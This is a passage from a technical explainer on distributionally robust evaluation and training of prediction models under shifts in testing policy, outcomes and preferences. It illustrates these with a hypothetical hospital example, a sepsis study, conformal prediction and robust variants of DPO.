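| P(X, Y), everything | 0.50 | 44% to 94% | At most 78% |
| P(X), order and result | 0.326 | 33% | 0% |

In the second row, the worst case leaves out the healthy untested patients, on whom the model makes no mistakes. The conditional set must keep half of its patients healthy, which accounts for the difference between 0.44 and 0.40.

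The set over P(X) includes distributions that no testing policy could produce and leaves out some that a policy could. Its worst case contains no positive results and reduces the proportion of sick patients to a third, and a new testing policy could do neither. The set also excludes every policy that changes the share of the sick among untested patients, so its worst-case error rate of 0.326 understates the risk from a policy change. Choosing a smaller s doesn't fix this, because no change in P(X) can raise the error rate above 0.37, the highest conditional risk in any column of the hospital's table, which is for patients with a negative test. If doctors tested all of the healthy patients and none of the sick, the error rate would be 0.60.

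The P(X) figure can also be the higher of the two. At s = 0.7 it is 0.316, slightly above the 0.314 for the testing policy. Neither figure bounds the other, so a reviewer worried about both kinds of change has to compute both.

### Estimating the worst case from records

With a single binary Z and a single binary W, simple averages are enough to estimate the conditional risks. Real policies depend on age and other variables with many values, so Subbaswamy and colleagues use machine-learning models to estimate the conditional risk and the threshold. Their procedure has five steps.

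1. Divide the evaluation records into K folds of equal size.
2. Set one fold aside. On the others, fit a regression that predicts the model's loss from W and Z, and call its prediction r̂.
3. On the same records, fit a quantile regression that predicts, from Z alone, the level that a fraction s of the r̂ values exceed. This is η̂.
4. Apply both fits to the fold set aside. Let ĥ be 1 for a record if r̂ exceeds η̂, and 0 otherwise.
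5. Repeat this for every fold and average over all N records:

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat\eta_i + \frac{1}{s}(\hat r_i-\hat\eta_i)_+ + \frac{1}{s}\,\hat h_i\,(\ell_i-\hat r_i)\right].$$

A flexible regression partly memorises the losses it was fitted to. Without the folds, it would select patients whose losses happened to be high, and the estimate would move towards the joint worst case.

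The last term in the brackets is the debiasing term, which averages zero when r̂ is correct. Suppose the regression smooths too much and predicts a risk of 0.8 instead of 1 for sick patients without a test. The first two terms alone then give 0.34 for the hospital. The debiasing term compares the prediction with the actual losses of these patients, who are 15% of the total, and adds 0.15 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.06, which restores the correct value of 0.40.

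Adding up the terms shows why this works in general. For a selected record, r̂ cancels and leaves η̂ + (ℓ − η̂)/s, and for any other record only η̂ remains. The fitted risks thus determine which records are selected, but the value comes from the observed losses. A small error in η̂ also cancels on average, because the procedure selects a fraction s of the records at each value of Z. Wrong selections do some harm, but they mostly affect records close to the threshold, where they change the result very little.

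Under the paper's assumptions, the estimate has an approximately normal distribution around the true value, with an error of order 1/√N. The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\,\frac{\hat\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the bracketed terms. For the hospital with 10,000 records and accurate regressions, the interval is 0.40 ± 0.014. For the ordinary error rate it would be 0.25 ± 0.008. The variance grows roughly as 1/s². A heavily regularised regression can also smooth away rare groups with high losses, and the estimate is then too low when s is small.

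The assumptions are that both fitted functions converge to the true ones and that their largest errors shrink faster than N^(−1/3). This rate is slower than the final estimate's N^(−1/2), and some neural networks can achieve it. If the fits don't converge to the true functions, for example because the regression leaves out an important interaction, the worst-case estimate is wrong however many records there are. If they converge too slowly, the estimate may still approach the truth, but the confidence interval may be wrong.

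The theory also assumes that no positive fraction of patients has a conditional risk exactly equal to the threshold, which fails whenever W is discrete, as a test order is. In the hospital, 70% of the sick have a conditional risk of exactly 0.2, the threshold. The rule "select if the risk exceeds 0.2" takes 30% of the sick, and "select if it is at least 0.2" takes all of them, but the constraint requires half. Subbaswamy and colleagues solve this by adding a small random number between 0 and ε to each fitted risk before they fit the threshold. This breaks the ties at random, so two sevenths of the sick patients with a test enter the subpopulation. The worst-case risk changes by at most ε, which they set to 0.00001.

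### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues applied the method to a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data came from 278,947 emergency-department encounters at one hospital over four years, and 2.1% of the patients had sepsis. The model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. It used 17 features, drawn from vital signs, two laboratory tests, age and sex, along with indicators of which tests were missing. The researchers held out 10,000 patients for evaluation. They let decisions about which tests to order change, but held the joint distribution of sepsis, age and sex fixed.

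To check the estimate, they used 96,574 encounters from a second hospital in the same network. Its doctors ordered the white blood cell count about as often as those at the first, but measured lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood of severely ill patients, in 23% of encounters instead of 11%. At s = 0.39, the worst-case subpopulation from the first hospital also had a lactate ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy for that subpopulation was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well within the 95% confidence interval.

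A second model, trained to be insensitive to the testing policy, was more accurate on its worst subpopulations than the original model was on its worst. This advantage grew as s fell and was statistically significant at s = 0.1 and below. The original model was also more accurate than qSOFA, a simple bedside score for detecting deterioration, at every value of s. Both were compared on the subpopulations where the original model did worst, which if anything favoured qSOFA.

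The worst-case subpopulations also showed where the model would do badly. As s fell, the correlation between having sepsis and being tested declined. The same happens in the hypothetical hospital, where the correlation between disease and testing falls from 0.4 to −0.2 in the worst case with s = 0.5. Subbaswamy and colleagues conclude that the sepsis model will lose accuracy at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, although even doubling the ordering rate reduced accuracy only slightly. A reviewer could include this conclusion in a warning label.

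Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, describe the worst case automatically. Several of them work at the US Food and Drug Administration. They used 60,998 encounters and 91 patient characteristics to evaluate a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients. A rule-learning algorithm searched for short descriptions that distinguish the worst tenth of the data from the rest, and found 13 groups with poor performance. For patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, the probability that the model ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who didn't was 0.81, compared with 0.986 overall. When the researchers planted a single bad group in simulated data, the procedure found it 83% of the time. An exhaustive search found it 95% of the time but became far slower as the number of characteristics grew. The study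 leaves Z empty, so it allows a marginal shift in the 91 characteristics and does not isolate a policy. A reviewer could use similar rules to describe the worst testing policy.

### How much one pair of hospitals can validate

The comparison between the two hospitals could have exposed a serious failure and didn't, but it is much weaker as evidence that the bound will hold elsewhere. The researchers chose s = 0.39 to match the second hospital's ordering rate, a number that a reviewer of a new product would have to guess. The two hospitals also belong to the same network and have similar patients.

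A matching overall ordering rate doesn't guarantee that the second hospital's policy is in the set. With s = 0.39, the set allows the ordering rate to rise by a factor of at most 1/0.39 = 2.56 for any combination of sepsis, age and sex. Suppose the first hospital tests half of its oldest tenth of patients and one in fifteen of the others, while the second tests the same share of the oldest tenth but one in five of the others. The overall rate rises from 11% to 23%, as in the study, but the rate for younger patients triples. That policy is outside the set, so the estimated worst case may not cover it.

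The close agreement is also a little surprising, because one would expect an ordinary hospital to do better than the worst case. Its policy may happen to be near the worst one, or something else may have lowered the model's accuracy there. One candidate is the prevalence of sepsis, which was 2.1% at the first hospital and 2.8% at the second. A model that never predicted sepsis would therefore be 0.7 points less accurate at the second hospital, a difference that matters if the actual model's loss of accuracy was as small as the paper's description suggests.

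One weakness of accuracy is that it counts a missed case of sepsis the same as a false alarm. The evaluation sample also contains only about 210 patients with sepsis, and at s = 0.1 the worst case relies on about 21 of them. A more convincing validation would use many hospitals, fix s before looking at their data, and score missed cases separately.

### Doctors who test by severity

The assumption that P(L | O, Y) stays the same under a new policy fails if doctors choose which patients to test based on the severity of their illness, which is not recorded, and severity also affects the result.

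Suppose half of the hospital's sick patients have a severe form of the disease. Doctors test 90% of the severe patients and 50% of the mild ones, which averages 70%. The test is positive for every severe patient and for 44% of the mild ones, so it still detects 0.56/0.70 = 80% of the disease among the sick patients who get it. Now let the testing rates change to the 40% of the sick and 60% of the healthy from the worst case above. If the doctors reserve the tests for severe cases, every sick patient with a test has a positive result and the error rate is 0.36. If they treat severe patients at once and test only mild ones, the test misses 56% of the sick patients who get it, and the error rate is

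0.5 × (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.56) + 0.06 = 0.47.

The bound of 0.40 doesn't hold for this policy, even though the recorded testing rates are exactly those of the worst case.

Putting severity into Z remedies this, as with age in the earlier example. However, the worst-case risk at s = 0.5 falls to 0.36, because leaving all severe patients untested now counts as a much larger shift. The share of severe patients without a test would rise tenfold, from 10% to 100%, so only sets with s of 0.1 or less contain that policy. At s = 0.1, the worst-case risk is 0.60. An analyst who adds a variable to Z therefore also has to reconsider s.

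The remedy works only if the records contain severity or a good substitute for it, such as vital signs on arrival. The sepsis study had vital signs but left them out of Z, assuming that test orders depend only on sepsis and demographics. If doctors actually order lactate for patients who look ill, then in the study's shifted populations, raising the share of patients tested also raises the share with vital signs typical of tested patients, even though ordering a test doesn't change vital signs. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) lists among the method's assumptions that the fixed and changeable variables are chosen correctly and that the worst subpopulation resembles a shift that could really occur.

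Subbaswamy and colleagues extend their causal condition to unrecorded variables. Z then has to include the recorded variables that share a hidden cause with the test order, directly or through a chain of such links, and the direct causes of all these variables. This can help when hidden severity also affects something known before the order, such as the triage category. When severity affects the test result, the condition would require Z to include the result. But a result exists only after an order, so nobody can hold it fixed while the orders change.

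If the analyst has no substitute for severity, they can let the result shift along with the order, with Z = Y and W = (O, L). The hospital's worst-case risk at s = 0.5 is then 0.50. This bound covers the policy of testing only mild cases, but it is no lower than the joint bound, so the whole improvement from 0.50 to 0.40 came from the assumption about the laboratory.

If severity also determines whose diagnosis is recorded, the selective-labels problem returns. *Beyond the Training Distribution* evaluates a fixed model in that situation, using outcomes from selected patients at one site and the covariates of patients at another. But it estimates the error rate for one known population and does not search over possible testing policies.

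### Training a model that does not depend on the policy

An evaluator who finds a high worst-case risk may want a different model, but training against the conditional set won't necessarily produce one. At s = 0.5, no rule that assigns one fixed prediction to each column of the hospital's table has a lower worst-case risk than the original model's 0.40.

Another approach is to make predictions that do not depend on the policy. Policies can change a great deal during a model's lifetime. In the records used in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), orders for ciclosporin, one of the predictors of bloodstream infection, became rare after 2017. A model that had learned to treat a missing value as informative would then be relying on a pattern whose meaning had changed.

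Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, propose the surgery estimator, the method behind the more robust sepsis model. It starts from a selection diagram that marks the variables whose mechanisms may change. It then computes the prediction for a hypothetical world in which these variables take the values they had, but as if someone had assigned them without regard to the patient. In the hospital, this means deleting P(O | Y) from the product of factors and predicting from the rest:

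$$P(Y \mid L, \mathrm{do}(O)) \propto P(Y)\,P(L \mid O, Y).$$

Under the hypothetical assignment, written do(O), the probability of disease is 0.80 after a positive test, 0.20 after a negative one and 0.50 without a test. The ordinary model gives 0.90, 0.37 and 0.30 because it also uses the information in the doctor's decision to test, which the surgery estimator discards.

One way to fit such a model is to weight each patient by the inverse of the probability of the order that the patient received. The hospital's sick untested patients get a weight of 1/0.3 and the healthy untested ones get 1/0.7, which makes the two groups equally large. The sepsis study trained its robust model this way, again with orders that depended only on sepsis and demographics.

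The table below shows what the hospital would gain and lose. Nothing in the surgery model favours either prediction for an untested patient, so we assume it outputs each with probability 1/2.

| Share tested: sick, healthy | Original model, error rate | Surgery estimator, error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 30% (present) | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 50%, 10% (shortage) | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| 90%, 50% (generous) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
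| 40%, 60% (worst case at s = 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| 0%, 100% | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The surgery estimator loses ten points under each of the three realistic policies. It does better only when doctors test the healthy more often than the sick. Its predicted probabilities don't depend on the policy, but its error rate does, because the model has less information when fewer patients are tested. Real records contain other information about untested patients, which would make the coin toss unnecessary and probably reduce the loss.

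An older way to make a model invariant is to drop every feature whose relation to the outcome might change. Thams and colleagues mention a model that ignores all test-related features and predicts from age alone. They consider such models too conservative when the policy can change only within limits. In the hospital example, dropping the test order and the test result leaves no features to predict from, and the error rate is 0.50 under every policy.

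The surgery estimator can often keep more information than feature removal. In the 2018 paper's example, a model diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers, the records don't show who smokes, and prescription habits vary between hospitals. No non-empty subset of the features has a stable relation to lung cancer. The surgery estimator still uses P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin), so the absence of pain counts for less in a patient who takes a painkiller, but it no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking. The paper proves that the surgery estimator exists for every problem that feature removal can solve and for some that it can't. When some variables are hidden, it may be impossible to calculate the hypothetical distribution from the data. The algorithm then tries other combinations of variables and reports a failure if none works.

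The paper also connects the method to DRO. Under either of two conditions on the graph, the surgery estimator has the lowest possible worst-case squared error over all changes in the marked mechanisms, however large. But a model that ignores its inputs can sometimes match this guarantee. In the hospital example, the surgery estimator's expected squared error never exceeds 0.25, which no model can beat if doctors stop testing. A model that gives every patient a 50% chance of disease has the same worst case.

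Its experiments show the same trade-off. In a simulation of the aspirin example, ordinary regression had a lower error than the invariant methods in environments close to the training ones, but its error grew quickly in more distant ones. The surgery estimator did better than feature removal throughout. Another test used real data to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather in a season missing from the training data. The surgery estimator had the lowest error in three of eight cases, but in another it was clearly worse than ordinary regression, with a mean squared error of 54.8 compared with 47.7.

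Anchor regression, which protects against shifts up to a chosen size, had the lowest error in the other five cases, once in a tie with ordinary regression. It learns the directions in which the data tend to shift from a variable that influences the others but has no causes among them, such as the season. Yang and colleagues mention a newer related method, DRIG, which can learn these directions from several observed environments. *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (2025) takes a bound on the size and direction of the shift as an input, so a developer with some knowledge of the future need not protect against every possible shift. This adds a parameter to choose, and the guarantee holds only for shifts within the bound.

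For treatment decisions, *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms* (2025) finds the worst case over limited changes in the equations that generate the data. It proves that, in its setting, the worst-case distribution is the same for every treatment policy, so a developer can compute it once and then train against it. This is harder for diagnosis, because the testing policy that is worst for the hospital's original model is no worse for the surgery estimator than the present policy.

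Jeanselme and colleagues model the policy instead of removing it. Their neural network, DeepJoint, predicts survival and also when doctors will next order tests and which of 21 tests they will order. Modelling the ordering process made the survival predictions more robust to the difference between weekday and weekend admissions. Unlike the surgery estimator, DeepJoint gives no guarantee for a policy that differs greatly from those in the data.

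Information about missing tests may also be worth less at a single hospital than it appears in pooled data. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) studied conformal predictors, which output a set of possible outcomes designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. When the researchers pooled patients across hospitals, using the pattern of missing values narrowed a performance gap between patient groups. Averaged over 76 individual hospitals, the gap changed by −0.0045 for logistic regression, −0.0004 for a neural network and +0.0023 for boosted trees. None of the three changes differed clearly from zero after correcting for multiple comparisons.

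## Protecting against a change in how outcomes depend on covariates

A change in testing alters P(Y | X), but the analyst can trace it to a single decision. Often nobody can identify the cause of an outcome shift so precisely. For example, customers' tastes may change, or a hospital in another region may treat patients whose records look the same but whose lives differ. The analyst then has to let P(Y | X) itself change, within a limit, which is conditional DRO with Z = X and W = Y.

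### A worst case for each type of patient

Suppose first that P(X) stays as it is in the data. For each x, the worst case may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/s. The highest expected loss for that x is the CVaR of the loss given X = x, and the worst-case risk is its average over P(X):

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\left[\inf_{\eta}\left\{\frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_P[(\ell-\eta)_+\mid X]+\eta\right\}\right].$$

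Each x has its own threshold, as each value of Z did for testing policies, whereas joint DRO uses one threshold for everybody.

With the 0-1 loss and error rate e(x), the worst case for each x is e(x)/s, or 1 if that is smaller. In the hospital at s = 0.5, the error rate rises from 10% to 19% for patients with a positive test, from 37% to 74% for those with a negative test and from 30% to 60% for those without a test. The average over all patients is 0.06 + 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.50, the same as under joint DRO.

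The two values are equal because no column of the hospital's table has an error rate above 0.5. The worst case can therefore double the probability of every error by taking the added probability from correct cases in the same column. Joint DRO can't more than double it either. The two values are also equal for any other model that predicts the more likely of two labels for each x, as long as s is at least 0.5.

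Conditional and joint DRO give different worst-case risks when dividing by s would push the error rate above 100% in some groups but not others. Suppose two clinics each treat half of the patients, and a model is wrong for 10% of them at the first clinic and 70% at the second. At s = 0.5, conditional DRO lets the error rate rise to 20% at the first clinic and 100% at the second, which averages 0.60. Joint DRO gives 0.40/0.5 = 0.80, because it can also increase the second clinic's share of patients. In the hospital example at s = 0.25, the model could be wrong for everyone without a positive test and for 39% of those with one, so the worst-case risk is 0.81, compared with 1.00 under joint DRO.

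### A limit for each x or on the average

An analyst can also limit the outcome shift with a divergence. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts*, allow every P(Y | X = x) to move within a Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball of the same radius. The chain rule for this divergence shows how such a set differs from one ball around the joint distribution:

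$$D(Q_{X,Y}\|P_{X,Y}) = D(Q_X\|P_X)+\mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[D(Q_{Y\mid X}\|P_{Y\mid X})\big].$$

A joint ball limits only the sum of the divergence in P(X) and the average divergence in P(Y | X). With a radius of 0.05, the worst case could be a change in P(X) alone. It could also be a change in P(Y | X) for only a tenth of the patients, with P(X) unchanged and a divergence of 0.5 for each of them. A set that fixes P(X) and limits the divergence in P(Y | X) to 0.05 for every x excludes both.

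The worst-case risk under separate limits is therefore lower or equal, never higher. Separate limits suit a change that affects everybody moderately, such as a gradual change in taste, but are less suited to a new treatment for one rare condition, because the outcome shift for those few patients may be large even though the average shift is small.

### Unmeasured causes of the outcome

One way to justify a limit on the outcome shift is to ask how much an unrecorded variable could matter. Duchi and colleagues extend marginal DRO in this way. Let C be an unmeasured confounder, such as income in the earlier example of re-offending. The worst case is now any subpopulation of share s defined by X and C together, while P(Y | X, C) stays fixed, so P(Y | X) can change with the mix of incomes. The method assumes that

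$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X]-\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid X,C]\,\big|\le\delta$$

for practically every combination of X and C. It thus limits how much the confounder can affect the expected loss.

In the re-offending example, 30% of people with a certain type of offence offend again, but the rate is 60% among the quarter of them without a stable income. A model that predicts nobody will re-offend has an expected loss of 0.30 for the whole group and 0.60 for that quarter, so δ is 0.30. With s = 0.25, the worst case is that quarter, and the worst-case risk is 0.60. Marginal DRO would give 0.30, since everyone has the same X, and joint DRO would give 1.00. In general, the confounder can raise the marginal worst-case risk by at most δ.

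The extension changes the marginal DRO estimator by raising the cost of moving loss between records. With p = 2, it adds

$$\frac{2\delta}{\epsilon n^2}\sum_{i,j}B_{ij}$$

to that cost. Moving loss between two people with identical records now has a price too, because they may differ in C. More of each high loss therefore stays where it is. At δ = 0 the procedure is marginal DRO, and as δ grows, all transport stops and it becomes joint DRO.

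The guarantee is weaker than for marginal DRO. Duchi and colleagues prove that the computed value is an upper bound, up to sampling error, but they don't prove that the trained model comes close to the lowest achievable bound. The upper bound also depends on δ, which the analyst can't estimate from records that lack C.

In a simulation, a hidden variable moved the outcomes of the 85% majority by up to 1 in either direction. As its effect grew, models trained with a larger δ had a lower worst-case loss, although δ only roughly matched the size of the effect. Ordinary training and joint DRO did worse. This supports the method when the analyst has a reasonable idea of what δ should be, but an analyst who knows only that income matters may not.

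### Known covariates and unknown outcomes

A hospital considering a model usually has records of its own patients' covariates, even if it doesn't yet know their outcomes, so it can measure the change in P(X) and needs a worst case only for P(Y | X).

When doctors became more reluctant to test in the earlier example, a reviewer who reweighted the old records to match the new covariates expected an error rate of 0.267, but the true rate was 0.33. The reviewer can also allow for an outcome shift. The probability that an untested patient is sick rose by a factor of 1.28, and no other probability in P(Y | X) rose by more. A set with s = 0.78 is therefore just large enough, and it gives a worst-case risk of 0.267/0.78 = 0.34. Joint DRO has to allow a weight of 1.79 to include the same change, which gives a worst-case risk of 0.25 × 1.79 = 0.45.

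*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2024) applies the same division to conformal prediction. The method has four steps, described here for a target coverage of 90%, which means that the output sets contain the true outcome for at least 90% of new cases.

1. Fit a model on half of the old data. On the other half, compute a score for each case, such as the distance between the prediction and the outcome.
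2. Train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones by their covariates. Its estimated odds that a case is new give the weight of each old case.
3. Find a percentile of the weighted scores, somewhat above the 90th to allow for an outcome shift.
4. For each new case, output all outcomes whose score is at most that percentile.

The third step needs the lowest coverage that an outcome shift of a given size could cause. For a KL radius of ρ = 0.01, a set that covers 93.7% of outcomes under the old P(Y | X) still covers at least 90% under the new one, so the method uses the 93.7th percentile.

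Ai and Ren prove that the sets reach their target coverage if the weights are exact and the outcome shift stays within ρ for every x. The guarantee holds on average over new cases, so coverage can be lower for some types of patient. Errors in the estimated weights reduce coverage further. A second version also estimates how the scores depend on X. Apart from a sampling term, its loss of coverage depends on the product of the two estimation errors, so a good estimate of either the weights or the scores' dependence on X can compensate for a poor estimate of the other.

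Both new methods were compared with ordinary conformal prediction, a version that only reweights the covariates, and a joint version, in a simulation with 50 covariates and a true outcome shift of about 0.01. The new methods covered almost exactly 90% of outcomes when ρ was 0.01, while the ordinary and reweighted versions covered too few.

The simulated shift was, however, the worst possible for this target. It multiplied by 1.59 the probability of outcomes more than 1.86 standard deviations from their mean, which is almost exactly where the 93.7% interval ends. The allowance is therefore no larger than necessary against an adversarially chosen shift. A typical shift of the same size would leave the sets' coverage above 90%.

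The joint version often returned infinitely long intervals because its KL ball had to cover the covariate shift as well as the outcome shift. In the simulation with the largest covariate shift, the change in P(X) alone has a KL divergence of 0.64, and a joint ball that also allows for the outcome shift needs a radius of 0.65. At that radius, the interval must use the 99.994th percentile of the scores, and 1,000 scores are too few to give a finite interval at that level.

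Tests on three other datasets, with a target of 80%, showed the same pattern. One model was trained to predict income on census records from New York and tested on records from South Dakota. Another was trained on a study of how people share headlines about COVID-19 and tested on a replication of that study. The third dataset described real students, but Ai and Ren simulated the outcomes and hid two covariates to create confounding. In all three, the methods that did not allow for outcome shifts missed the target, the joint version was far too cautious, and the new methods came close to 80% for a wide range of ρ.

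### Separate limits for contexts and rewards

If the future P(X) is also unknown, the analyst can set a separate limit on each change. Mu, Chandak and colleagues (2022) do this in *Factored DRO* for contextual bandits, which are decision problems where a policy observes a context, chooses an action and receives a reward for that action only. In one of their examples, a campaign decides which letter, if any, to send to each voter, and the reward depends on whether the person votes. By the next election, both the population and the effect of each letter may have changed.

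The method sets one KL radius for the contexts and another for the rewards. It first finds the lowest expected reward q(x, a) for each context x and action a. It then finds the distribution of contexts that is worst for the policy π, given those values:

$$V(\pi)=\inf_{Q_X}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q_X}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,q(X,a)\Big].$$

Both searches reduce to a problem with one unknown. The lowest expected value of a quantity R within a KL radius of ρ is

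$$\sup_{\alpha>0}\left\{-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}_P[e^{-R/\alpha}]-\alpha\rho\right\}.$$

When rewards are either 0 or 1, the policy with the highest average reward in the old population also has the highest worst-case average reward over a joint set, for the same reason that joint DRO doesn't change the best classifier.

Joint DRO can prefer an action that does worse when the proportions of the groups change, as the success rates in one of the paper's simulations show. One action succeeds 35% of the time in every group. Another succeeds 50% of the time in groups that make up 80% of the training data, but only 20% of the time in the rest. Giving everybody the second action yields a success rate of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44, so joint DRO never prefers the first action, whatever the radius. If the proportions reverse, the second action's success rate falls to 0.26, while the first's stays at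 0.35. An uncertainty set that limits the shift in contexts separately can include this reversal without also including distributions in which every letter stops working.

Mu and colleagues tested the method on this simulation, on 2,407 images with six possible labels, and on a voting experiment with 180,000 people. For the voting data, they trained on one city and tested on others, chosen for their very different populations. In all three settings, the method outperformed ordinary training, joint DRO and a method that penalises variance. In the simulation, this held even though the other robust methods could use the best radius for each test population. Ordinary training did better, however, when the population hardly changed.

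These experiments give more evidence about shifts in contexts than about shifts in rewards, because the main tests used a reward radius of only 0.001. In a separate simulation where only the rewards shifted, the factored and joint methods did about equally well. With continuous rewards, joint DRO also learned good policies, though the factored method was somewhat better.

The theory requires a finite number of contexts, each of which occurs often enough to estimate its rewards. Wang and colleagues remove this restriction when P(X) is fixed or known. At every x, the dual problem has two unknowns, which they estimate as smooth functions of x. They solve the problem once for each action instead of once for each possible policy, which makes the search feasible. Cross-fitting and a debiasing term, as in the estimator for testing policies, limit the effect of errors in the estimated functions.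 The learned policy's worst-case reward falls short of the best achievable one by order n^(−1/2), and they prove that no method can achieve a better rate.

The proof requires that the lowest possible reward is not too common. For a KL radius of 0.1, its probability has to be below e^(−0.1), about 90%, for every type of person and every action. This could matter in one of the paper's datasets, where the reward is whether an unemployed person in France finds a job within six months. If more than about 90% of some group remain unemployed, the worst case for that group is that nobody finds work.

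In a simulation with 19,500 cases and a radius of 0.1, the estimated worst-case reward, which the new method was designed to maximise, was 0.168 for that method and 0.062 for a joint method. Wang and colleagues also drew 100 random outcome shifts of this size, and the lowest reward under any of them was 0.217 for the new method and 0.202 for the joint one. This suggests that the practical advantage is much smaller unless the actual shift is close to the worst one.

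### Training language models on preferences

Developers often train language models on comparisons between two answers to the same prompt. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns to make the preferred answer more probable and the other less probable, relative to a reference model. The margin m measures how strongly the model favours the preferred answer, and the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The data come from three factors:

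$$P(\text{prompt})\,P(\text{answers}\mid\text{prompt})\,P(\text{preference}\mid\text{prompt, answers}).$$

Robust versions of DPO differ in which of these factors they let change. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, place a single Wasserstein or KL ball around all of them. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, object that the worst case may then put much weight on very unlikely prompts or answers. Their method lets only the preferences change. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, set separate limits on how far preferences, prompts and the proportions of user groups can change.

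| Method | May shift | Stays fixed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDPO and KLDPO, Xu and colleagues | Prompts, answers and preferences, under one limit | Nothing | Substantially better alignment when preferences shift |
| DPO-PRO, Kim and colleagues | Preferences given the prompt and answers | Prompts and answers | More robust to noisy preferences than DPO and its earlier variants |
| TPO, Jian and Yang | Groups, prompts and preferences, under separate limits | Answers given the prompt | Better than or comparable to DPO and other robust variants under several shifts |

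DPO-PRO makes the model less confident where annotators disagree. Let q be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. The worst case within a χ²-ball of radius ρ moves this share by √(ρq(1 − q)) against whichever answer the model favours. With ρ = 0.04 and q = 70%, a sufficiently flexible model would learn a preference of 61% instead of 70%. At the same ρ, it would treat any majority below about 60% as a tie.

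If there is only one label per comparison, q is 0 or 1, the adjustment is zero, and the method is ordinary DPO. A developer can avoid this by replacing the label 1 with a slightly smaller number. TPO still adjusts the loss in this case, because it allows a fixed probability that any preference flips. A flip raises the loss by exactly the margin, m, so TPO also discourages overconfidence. With a flip probability of 0.1, for example, a margin of 3 adds 0.3 to the loss.

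Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on 60,000 comparisons, using a reward model to supply the true preferences and then reversing a fraction of them. If the true preference is 90% and a fifth of the labels are flipped, the preference in the training data is 74%. With ρ = 0.04, DPO-PRO lowers this to 65%, even further from the true value. The reported gain probably comes from reducing the influence of ambiguous comparisons, since it can't come from recovering the strength of the true preferences.

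The papers also disagree about prompts. Kim and colleagues consider prompts reliable because developers control how they are collected and can always collect more. Jian and Yang expect prompts to vary between subjects and over time. Developers control the prompts used in training but not what users will ask, so there is a strong case for a separate limit on how far the prompts may shift when a model has a wide range of users.

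Both methods hold the answers fixed, because the dataset already contains them. But after training, the model writes its own answers, which may differ from those the annotators compared. Collecting new comparisons of the model's answers during training, as iterative versions of DPO do, addresses this difference more directly than enlarging the uncertainty set.

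## Setting how large a shift to allow

Defining an uncertainty set requires choosing its size as well as what may change. In *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022) describe choosing this size in a principled way as a longstanding open problem, and say the choice is often the most important modelling decision in an evaluation. In the hospital example, the worst-case error rate under a change in testing policy ranges from 0.25 to 0.60, depending on the share s.

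### Shares of all patients and shares of each group

In joint and marginal DRO, s is a fraction of all patients, whereas in conditional DRO it is a fraction of the patients at each value of Z. With s = 0.2, the worst case in joint or marginal DRO can consist of one clinic's patients if they make up a fifth of the total. If Z includes the clinic, conditional DRO keeps each clinic's present share of the patients, however small s is.

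The difference is large when s is small. Suppose s = 0.15. If disease and test order may both shift, the worst case consists of the 15% of patients who are sick and untested, and the model is wrong for all of them. If only the testing policy may shift, half of the patients must be healthy. The model is wrong for at most 20% of that healthy half, so the worst-case risk is 0.60.

A reviewer who wants to protect groups that make up at least a tenth of the patients can therefore set s = 0.1 in marginal DRO. In conditional DRO, s = 0.1 means that doctors may make any test order, or any decision not to test, up to ten times as often for each type of patient, which is unrelated to group size.

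### The testing rates that a share permits

Let p be the present probability of a test for some type of patient, and q the probability under a new policy. No weight within that type may exceed 1/s. Patients with a test have a weight of q/p, so q is at most p/s. Patients without one have a weight of (1 − q)/(1 − p), so 1 − q is at most (1 − p)/s. Since q is a probability, it also has to lie between 0 and 1. Together, these limits give

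$$\max\left\{0,\ \frac{p-1+s}{s}\right\} \;\le\; q \;\le\; \min\left\{\frac{p}{s},\ 1\right\}.$$

For the hospital, where doctors test 70% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, the ranges widen quickly.

| Share s | Sick patients tested | Healthy patients tested | Worst-case error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 62.5% to 87.5% | 12.5% to 37.5% | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 50% to 100% | 0% to 50% | 0.35 |
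| 0.5 | 40% to 100% | 0% to 60% | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 25% to 100% | 0% to 75% | 0.475 |
| 0.3 | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0.60 |

The same value of s can be very permissive for a common test and strict for a rare one, because the width of the range depends on p as well as s. At s = 0.5, a test that half of some group now receives could be given to everyone in the group or to no one, while a test that 2% receive could be given to at most 4%.

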